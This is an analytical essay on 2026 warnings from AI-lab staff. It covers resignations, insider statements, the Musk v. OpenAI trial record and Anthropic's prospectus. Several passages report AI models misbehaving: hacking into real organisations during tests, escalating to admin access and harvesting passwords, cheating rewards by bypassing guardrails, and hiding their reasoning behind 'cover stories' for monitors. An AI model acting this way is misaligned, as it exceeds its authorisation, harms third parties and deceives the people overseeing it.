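Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models' thinking, called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and posted a longer one, which he marked as personal. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

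He also wrote that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the common suspicion that worried juniors work for untroubled bosses is wrong. But he gave no numbers, and he was presumably generalizing from people he knows, many of whom work on safety at Anthropic. The company's most senior people include founders who started it partly because they were worried, so senior staff there would tend to be more concerned even if nobody grew more afraid as they were promoted. Senior staff may also have seen more alarming results, or may feel safer admitting fear. A survey of rank and risk estimates at several labs could test the claim.

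Marks was more specific than Hubinger about the lack of a plan. He wrote that researchers have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour, but none that align them robustly. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make models good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

Success would depend on each generation doing the job better than the last. Suppose every generation has a 5% chance of producing a badly misaligned successor. The chance that ten generations all turn out well is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. If the failure rate instead starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance that the whole chain succeeds stays at about 90%, however long it gets. The plan could work well if alignment improves quickly, but the first steps carry most of the risk, and people have to take those with today's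 methods.

One of Marks's examples is loosely worded. He wrote that models from several developers had recently "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments" and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to. That fairly describes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In Anthropic's incidents, as Gonzales explains, the company had given its models hacking exercises and mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. The models reached real organisations without having to break out of a secure environment, and Anthropic later found that they had discounted signs that the systems were real.

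Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Two OpenAI safety staff members wrote in a personal capacity that they also thought labs should slow down. According to Slashdot, CNN counted dozens of supporters across the industry. paddo also lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the people who confirmed the thread, but his essay appeared two days before the thread.

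No current colleague seems to have publicly disputed Coxon's account under their own name. Some probably disagreed, since Anthropic had thousands of employees and only a few replied. But they had little to gain from arguing with a popular departing colleague and a senior scientist on a subject where sounding complacent is embarrassing. The lack of public disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the named replies are.

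### The companies' answers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded at first to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Anthropic then told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and told WIRED that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI. It has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competing labs to coordinate. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, by paddo's count.

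On 13 September, a day after publishing his own call for pacing, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They agreed about the danger, but Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wanted to slow progress without halting training. Amodei could agree with Coxon without criticising his own company, because Coxon had said that Anthropic wasn't yet compromising on safety.

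paddo argues that earlier resignations met with silence from inside the labs and that this one spread because colleagues confirmed it. The contrast isn't quite so sharp. When Jan Leike criticised OpenAI in 2024, Sam Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The new element in 2026 was that employees who were staying in their jobs gave details that their company had not, including a probability of extinction and the admission that no plan existed.

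### Earlier departures

| Who | Company and date | Role | Main stated reason | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Research and policy leaders | Wanted to develop AI according to their own, more cautious vision | Founded Anthropic |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | Pioneer of neural networks | Wanted to speak freely about the dangers | Independent speaker |
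| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance researcher | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI neared human level | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of the team for aligning superintelligence | Safety had lost out to products | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Founded a nonprofit for auditing AI companies |
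| Steven Adler | OpenAI, November 2024 | Safety researcher | Frightened by the pace, with alignment unsolved | Independent writer |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | Pressure to set values aside, in a world "in peril" | Planned to study poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Economist | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT | Research and writing outside the labs |
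| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | A reckless race to superintelligence | Said he was leaving the industry |

Hinton, Kokotajlo, Adler and Coxon were all clearly worried about losing control of AI or about extinction. Leike left for similar reasons. He led a team meant to work out how to align superintelligence, and said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Brundage is a mixed case. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for human-level AI, and that the world wasn't either, but he presented this as an ordinary view inside the company and said he was leaving mainly to work independently.

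Hitzig argued in The New York Times that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that an advertising business would give OpenAI a reason to exploit this information. Her argument does not depend on whether AI could cause human extinction.

Sharma is the hardest to classify. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. His farewell letter mentioned AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not describe any decision that had gone wrong. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Many newspapers reported it as a warning about AI safety, which it partly was, but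 readers cannot tell from it what Anthropic should have done differently.

The resignations were less unified than people sometimes claim. Lichtenberg includes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, among the people who left over safety in 2024. Safety was probably part of his reason, since he had helped to remove Altman the previous November and went on to found a lab called Safe Superintelligence. But in his farewell post, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build human-level AI safely.

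Other departures had little to do with extinction. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, reportedly complained in an internal message that the company had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI (The American Bazaar). Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he thought AI labs were hugely overvalued, though he still held $700,000 in OpenAI equity (Roytburg, 2026, *'I'm just stuck'*).

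After Coxon, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit by early October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should be run like nuclear plants. He was proposing a way to operate dangerous technology safely, which is closer to Amodei's position than to a ban.

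Where people went next is also evidence of what they believed. Amodei's group and Leike left one frontier lab for another, and Sutskever started a third. Their moves suggest they objected to how OpenAI was building AI, or to who was in charge, rather than to anyone building it at all. Coxon had made the same move from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. Kokotajlo, Brundage and Adler stopped building frontier models but kept working on AI policy and safety. Coxon may do the same, since he told WIRED he might write independent commentary or work for an auditor.

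### What each person gave up

Some critics of the labs may want attention or a new job more than they want change. Giving up money to speak out is evidence of sincerity if sincere critics are more willing to do it than insincere ones. Suppose half of all critics are sincere, and that one in ten sincere critics would give up $1 million to speak, but only one in a hundred insincere critics would. A critic who gives up $1 million is then sincere with a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. The test stops working if insincere critics would value the rewards of speaking out at more than $1 million.

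Kokotajlo passes this test best. When he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, he expected to lose nearly $2 million and couldn't have known that the company would back down. The loss he expected is the relevant evidence of his sincerity, even if he ended up losing less.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value because he hasn't said publicly how many Anthropic shares he would have received. If he had stayed two more months, he would have begun to own them in about early November, shortly before they started trading. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the suspicion that he was advertising its technology.

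But he still holds equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. He criticised both companies, when he could have profited from damaging only Anthropic, and a ban on improving models would probably reduce the value of his shares. Holding them therefore makes his sincerity slightly more believable. However, he gained sudden fame, and Gizmodo thinks he has more career options than before. He couldn't have counted on this when he resigned, because most protest resignations get far less attention.

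Leike's move cost him less, and his resignation isn't evidence of a large financial sacrifice. He joined Anthropic within weeks, and anyone who held Anthropic shares from 2024 until the listing did extremely well. His criticism of OpenAI was also useful to his new employer. This doesn't mean he was insincere, and at Anthropic he went back to the alignment research he said OpenAI had neglected.

The founders of Anthropic are an example of how much hindsight can distort judgements about why people resign. They left good jobs for a start-up that might have failed, and became very rich when it succeeded. Their later fortune doesn't prove that they left for money, but we also can't tell from their departure how much they were motivated by concern for safety and how much by the wish to run their own lab.

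Hinton was 75 and near the end of his career when he left Google, so he had less to lose than a 27-year-old. He also had little to gain, because he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field. Sharma gave up a senior position nine months before Anthropic's shares began trading, and announced no start-up. His sacrifice is decent evidence that he was sincere, but his letter was too vague to make clear what he believed.

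A promise to give something up is weaker evidence than actually giving it up. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, promised in a statement quoted by Slashdot to "burn my equity to the ground" if that would raise the odds of survival by 1%. Nobody can offer that trade, so Thomas will never have to keep the promise. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, and most people who believed the risk was real would presumably make the same promise.

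Even a large personal sacrifice shows only that someone believes a claim. Ho also spoke against his own financial interest when he criticised the value of shares he still owned, but his sincerity doesn't make his valuation correct. Coxon and Kokotajlo could both be sincere and wrong about how dangerous the next few years will be. Their opinions aren't fully independent, because Coxon has praised *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's group published.

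### Who leaves loudly

Public resignations over-represent worried people, because someone who leaves for better pay or a shorter commute rarely writes publicly about it. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are very worried about extinction, and 10% of each group leaves in a year, or 100 worried people and 400 others. If 5% of the worried leavers publish their reasons but only 0.5% of the rest do, five of the seven published resignations will come from worried people, which is 71%, even though they make up only 20% of the staff.

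The number of warnings also depends on how many people the labs employ. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023 and more than ten times as many by mid-2026. If its staff had kept resigning in protest at the same rate, protest resignations should have grown about as much. Yet the table lists four OpenAI departures in 2024 and only one in 2026, or two with Robinson. The list is incomplete, and many of the most worried people may have left early. But continued resignations aren't evidence that a growing share of staff is alarmed.

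Some worried people don't appear in the public record. Before OpenAI changed its exit terms in 2024, some left under agreements that stopped them from criticising it. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside. *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* said Coxon should have stayed, and asked whether he could have helped Anthropic more from within.

Whether to resign or stay probably depends on the job, so Coxon, Hubinger and Marks could agree completely about the risk and still be right to make different choices. After four months in pretraining, Coxon can't have had much influence over strategy, and if he was right about the race, his daily work was adding to the danger. Hubinger and Marks work on making models safer, and Marks wrote that he stays because he hopes his research will reduce the chance of extinction.

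Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not tell everyone to quit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also quotes his question. Employees can call for different conditions without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks did the next day.

### What replies from inside add

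A company can't easily dismiss the head of its alignment research as disgruntled or out of date, as it could a former employee, because he sees current results and has kept his job. Hubinger and Marks also had a reason to say nothing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Their replies were therefore better evidence about the situation inside the company than Coxon's thread alone.

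Speaking up was probably less risky at Anthropic than elsewhere. The company had always said AI could be catastrophic, and its chief executive had signed the July letter. Hubinger's estimate of the risk was striking but didn't contradict company policy. Saying there was no plan was bolder, because customers and investors might reasonably expect a company built around safety to have one.

The replies also came from a narrow group: Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Thomas all work on safety at the same company. They have the same training and read the same internal results, so their accounts don't independently confirm each other. The same account from a pretraining manager at Google or a product manager at Meta would have added more.

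Colleagues may also have influenced one another. Zvi Mowshowitz described the response as a preference cascade, in which people reveal a belief they already held once they see others doing so. In an information cascade, people instead adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Lichtenberg warns that a cascade can make people appear to agree more than they do. Statements from before the thread help distinguish the two kinds. Marks had already signed the July letter, and a year earlier Amodei had put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. For them at least, Coxon's resignation changed what they said in public more than what they believed.

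Staff who want to use their influence may not have long to do it. According to Slashdot, some told CNN that their bargaining power will fall as AI learns to do their work, because companies will be able to replace them with models. A lab that needs its researchers has to take a threat to resign seriously, but if models can do the same research, the lab could lose a hundred worried employees and continue at nearly the same speed.

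## Anonymous accounts and court records

People who write essays, sign letters or announce their resignations choose their own words. Leaks and lawsuits can reveal things a company wanted to keep private, although somebody still chooses what to leak and which documents to show a jury.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills published an account of worry inside Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Insiders disagreed about whether to keep training new models.

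The report gives two technical reasons for the worry. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safety guardrails. The second is that the strongest internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Jakub Pachocki had made a milder version of this point in his September essay. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

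By late 2026, lab staff were also debating whether, as a safety measure, to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The researchers who had predicted such a policy to Field and colleagues in 2025 mostly gave commercial reasons for it.

Employees who understood what releasing the models would mean said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

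An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The company also pointed out that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. In these replies, neither company denied that staff had doubts, and neither answered the complaint about executives.

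### What "many employees" could mean

Two dozen sources are enough to establish that there is a debate and that some insiders want training to stop, but not how common that view is. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources work at each company, how many are outsiders, or how Axios found them. Even if there were 30 sources, all current employees, they would be about 0.2% of the roughly 15,800 people at the two companies.

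Sources can describe their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, so the report may reflect the views of far more than 30 people. If each source knew the views of 20 colleagues, with no overlap, they would cover 600 people, or just under 4% of the staff. But people mostly know the opinions of those they work with, so when a safety researcher says "many of us are worried," that could be true of the safety team but not of the company as a whole.

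The word "many" is also vague. A reporter could fairly use it for about 800 people, which would be 5% of the staff, or for about 7,900, which would be half. By the evening *Pacing the Frontier* came out, 896 people from the two companies had signed it, but they only asked for the means to slow AI down. Nobody has published a count of employees who think their company's best model is too dangerous to release.

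Headlines made the claim stronger. Axios' headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) appeared the same day and credited Axios, so it isn't independent confirmation. No other news organisation appears to have used its own sources to confirm or dispute the main claim since then.

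Other evidence supports parts of the account. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that brought a "noticeable improvement" in many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell them. This confirms that the company had a stronger model than the public did, but not that employees considered it too dangerous.

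There is also outside evidence that models are hard to control. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The article also quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the attack on Hugging Face. Worry inside the labs was therefore in the news more than three months before Mills's report, though the source quoted in August may also have spoken to Mills.

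Doubts about a release can also be temporary. OpenAI held back Astra in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, but released the model in September. The models that worried staff in November could be released too, either because researchers make them safer or because the companies accept more risk.

The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Samuel Marks's statement, quoted by Fortune in September, that more senior staff are more concerned. Marks may have been thinking of senior researchers at Anthropic, while some of the Axios sources may have meant business executives at OpenAI. Or executives may be frightened and carry on anyway. An employee who saw only their decisions could easily conclude that they didn't understand the danger.

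### The lawsuit and its outcome

The witnesses in *Musk v. OpenAI* were named and testified under oath, unlike the sources in the Axios report. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Sam Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's mission as a charity and enriching themselves. He wanted Altman removed and more than $130 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

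The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not rule on the accusations, as The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form. Musk said he would appeal.

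OpenAI won, but the verdict didn't settle whether its founders had misled Musk or whether Altman had lied to his board. The documents and testimony are still the best public evidence on both questions.

### The founders' private words in 2017

By early 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, more than they expected a nonprofit to raise. In a July email that OpenAI later published, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever estimated that AGI could be built "with less than $10B in hardware". The founders then discussed setting up a for-profit company.

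In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted briefly from notes of a call that September, writing that he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes. Musk had asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also a B-corp (a for-profit company with a public mission) or C-corp (an ordinary American company). He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form", but he was also planning a for-profit company, which the lawyers' short quotation left out.

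On the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be "to minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The remark is useful evidence that at least one founder talked about the danger in private, years before OpenAI had a product to sell. But Sutskever had some reason to use this language with Musk, who was worried about AI and was providing most of the money.

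The talks failed over control. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority stake and full control. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Altman told the jury that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, criticises Altman's candour on other matters but finds his account of this split more accurate than Musk's.

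Musk then wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. On 6 November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

OpenAI interprets the first line as Brockman's reason for refusing to make a promise he might break. That is a natural reading, but the second line is harder to explain innocently. In January 2026 the judge ruled that the notes could be read as evidence of intent to deceive, because Altman and Brockman had both given assurances about the nonprofit around that time (order quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). She decided only that a jury should consider the question, and the jury didn't reach it.

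OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's notes, but its own selection leaves out some of the most awkward lines. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes two of them. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later he wrote that it would be "nice to be making the billions". At the trial he said his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't donated most of it to the nonprofit (*Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

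These lines show that Brockman cared about becoming rich, but not that it was all he cared about. In the November notes he also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. People can want both to protect humanity and to make a billion dollars, and a private diary is one of the few places where they might admit to both.

### Why the board dismissed Altman

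In a sworn pretrial deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023. He was both chief scientist and a director at the time, and he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for supporting screenshots.

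He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He thought the right response was "termination". He didn't send the memo to Altman, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job, as Fortune (2023) reported. This was a politer version of what Sutskever had told them in private. The announcement gave no examples and didn't mention the complaint that Altman set executives against each other. Many people guessed that a technical breakthrough had frightened the directors, a theory Toner rejected in an interview reported by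 Fortune (2024).

The directors' later testimony supports her denial. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* lists more of her reasons, including Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and complaints from two members of his management team. She also said she learned of ChatGPT's release only because an employee asked another director whether the board knew. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

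The dispute over honesty did involve safety. One section of the memo was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed approval from a safety review board. Sutskever accused Altman of misrepresenting a colleague's opinion on this to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. McCauley worried about weak oversight at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety were about to get much higher. At the trial, Sutskever described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. If a board can't trust what its chief executive says, it can't tell whether a model has passed its safety checks, even if nobody on the board thinks the model is dangerous.

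The memo's evidence was weak for a document of its length. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever didn't check her account of GPT-4 Turbo with the colleague concerned, and he admitted in the deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

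The witnesses against Altman weren't fully independent of each other either. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner's starting point was a conversation with Sutskever. If the two managers who complained to the board were Sutskever and Murati, much of the case came from two people who had already discussed it with each other. But the directors knew some things firsthand, such as how they had learned about ChatGPT.

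In early 2024 the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing Altman's dismissal for a committee of OpenAI's new board. OpenAI's published summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers thought the directors had been free to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune (2024).

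That summary agrees with the testimony that no particular product or breakthrough prompted the dismissal. It is harder to reconcile with Sutskever's view that Altman's conduct made AGI less safe. OpenAI published only the summary (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't see how the lawyers dealt with that view. According to a magazine investigation quoted by thezvi, some board members said that continuing questions about the report's integrity could require another investigation.

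### How Altman came back

Sutskever hadn't expected OpenAI's employees to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. But nine out of ten signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever eventually signed it too.

In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's mission was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, so in principle a director could prefer no OpenAI to a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

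That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever didn't know which side had suggested it. He remembered a call in which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, while the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly. The merger would have combined two of the leading labs under people who had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leadership.

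Within days Altman was chief executive again. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

Some people who called for Altman's return were also worried about safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of AGI, testified that she signed the staff letter because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She was later concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones, and she left after OpenAI dissolved her team, according to Piedmont Exedra.

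### Risk, honesty, control and money

Musk has presented both the 2017 split and the 2023 dismissal as evidence that OpenAI betrayed its mission. The records show that several disputes were going on at the same time.

| Subject | Split with Musk, 2017–18 | Dismissal of Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | The founders wanted a company bound to a safety mission | Directors wanted reliable information as the stakes rose, and one allegation concerned a safety review |
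| Honesty | Brockman feared that a promise to stay a nonprofit would prove false | Sutskever accused Altman of lying, and directors doubted what he told them |
| Control | Musk wanted full control, and the others refused | Directors said Altman resisted oversight |
| Money | OpenAI needed billions, and Brockman wanted to be rich | Staff had a planned share sale at stake |

The people involved rarely argued about how likely AI was to kill everyone. Risk mattered mainly because it raised the stakes of the other disputes. If AGI could be the most powerful technology ever built, it matters a great deal who controls it and whether that person tells the truth. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will probably be very good with power, so choosing that person will be like choosing "between different politicians".

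The records also complicate the usual explanations of two departures. Sutskever's 2024 exit from OpenAI often appears on lists of resignations over safety, but when asked under oath why he left, he said he had "a big new vision" that seemed better suited to a new company. In his memo, he also claimed that Dario Amodei, while still at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. If so, Anthropic grew out of a struggle for control as well as a wish for more caution. But Sutskever admitted he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions, and the memo is one colleague's account of an old quarrel.

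### How litigation distorts the record

Private notes from the time are valuable because the people who wrote them weren't writing for the public and didn't know how things would turn out. Testimony given years later is less reliable. Sutskever, for example, often said he couldn't remember who had asked him for what, or when.

Each side also chooses the documents that help it. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer complained that highlighting had been added to many of the exhibits, and Musk's lawyer agreed that it had. Outside court, OpenAI runs a web page of "facts" about the case that attributes Musk's lawsuit to jealousy and regret. The public transcript of the deposition is also incomplete, jumping from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300.

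Lawyers can suggest a story through their questions without having to prove it. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's links to a charitable funder, the funder's links to Holden Karnofsky, and Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. The questions implied that Toner might have favoured Anthropic, but Sutskever knew only vaguely about some of the links. Musk's side did something similar with David Schizer, a nonprofit expert it paid $1,500 an hour. Schizer criticised OpenAI's governance on the assumption that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events, so his opinion is not evidence that those events happened.

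Witnesses also have interests that may affect their testimony. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI when he was deposed, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Both gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, which makes his harsh criticism of Altman more believable than it would be from someone with nothing to lose. But he now runs a competing lab, which may give him a reason to criticize Altman.

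Cross-examination partly corrects for these problems, because it brings out facts that the side calling the witness would not have raised. Questions from OpenAI's lawyer showed that Sutskever had checked little of the memo. Campbell, a witness for Musk, conceded that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

Neither side in a lawsuit, however, has to ask about everything that matters to the public. Sutskever had also sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman, and his lawyers had a copy. When Musk's lawyer complained that they hadn't handed it over, Sutskever's lawyer replied that nobody had asked for it.

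## Company documents, actions and lobbying

Most of what outsiders know about a lab's position comes from texts it chose to publish, though courts can make a company hand over private papers. Some of the published texts bind the company more than others. A chief scientist who exaggerates a danger in an essay risks embarrassment, but a company that misleads investors about the same danger can face legal action.

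### Which texts commit a company

The table ranks the main kinds of text from most to least binding.

| Text | Whose view it is | What can happen if it is false or the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing | The company's | Investors and regulators can sue |
| Published safety framework | The company's | California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework its law requires |
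| Risk report or system card (a report on one model) | The company's | California can penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Official statement or unsigned post | The company's | Mostly bad publicity |
| Signed essay | The author's, except where it makes promises for the company | Bad publicity for both |
| Employee's post | The employee's | The employee loses credibility |

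Securities law requires a company to tell investors the truth, but a prospectus contains few promises about how the company will train its models. Safety frameworks mostly cover conduct, but companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic addresses legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, and a regulator who wanted to enforce the law would start with those.

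Where a text is published doesn't reliably show whose view it expresses. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published two posts on its site, a signed essay by Jakub Pachocki and a post with no named author. In the unsigned post, OpenAI admitted that it didn't yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. That admission is a company position, whereas the warnings in Pachocki's essay are his own. Dario Amodei, by contrast, uses his personal website to make promises on Anthropic's behalf.

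Companies and their employees can also seem to disagree when they are talking about different things. When Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, Anthropic responded to the publicity by praising its safeguards. But City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger had stressed that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. His estimate is therefore compatible with good safeguards on today's models.

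### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each, or roughly $79 billion before fees.

In the most important passage on catastrophe in its SEC filing, Anthropic writes that "[c]oncerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outside researchers, officials and others in the industry. The concern is that, without appropriate safeguards, sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) quotes this passage at length, along with Anthropic's admission that its present safeguards "are incomplete" and have sometimes failed. The two statements are more worrying together, although the first is about future models and the second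 is about today's.

Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. The wording does hide who is worried. The people "within our organization" include Amodei, who has elsewhere given a 25% risk estimate and described how AI agents could take over the internet. The prospectus passage gives no probability, date or scenario.

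On other subjects, the prospectus is more specific than the essays. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator rights. It then collected more passwords and keys, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to escape oversight.

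The company also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The prospectus and the essays are hardest to reconcile on recursive self-improvement. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Three weeks after the filing, Amodei asked for a law to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He can consistently want both, because a law would hold back his rivals too, but until one passes, investors are funding the process he wants governments to limit.

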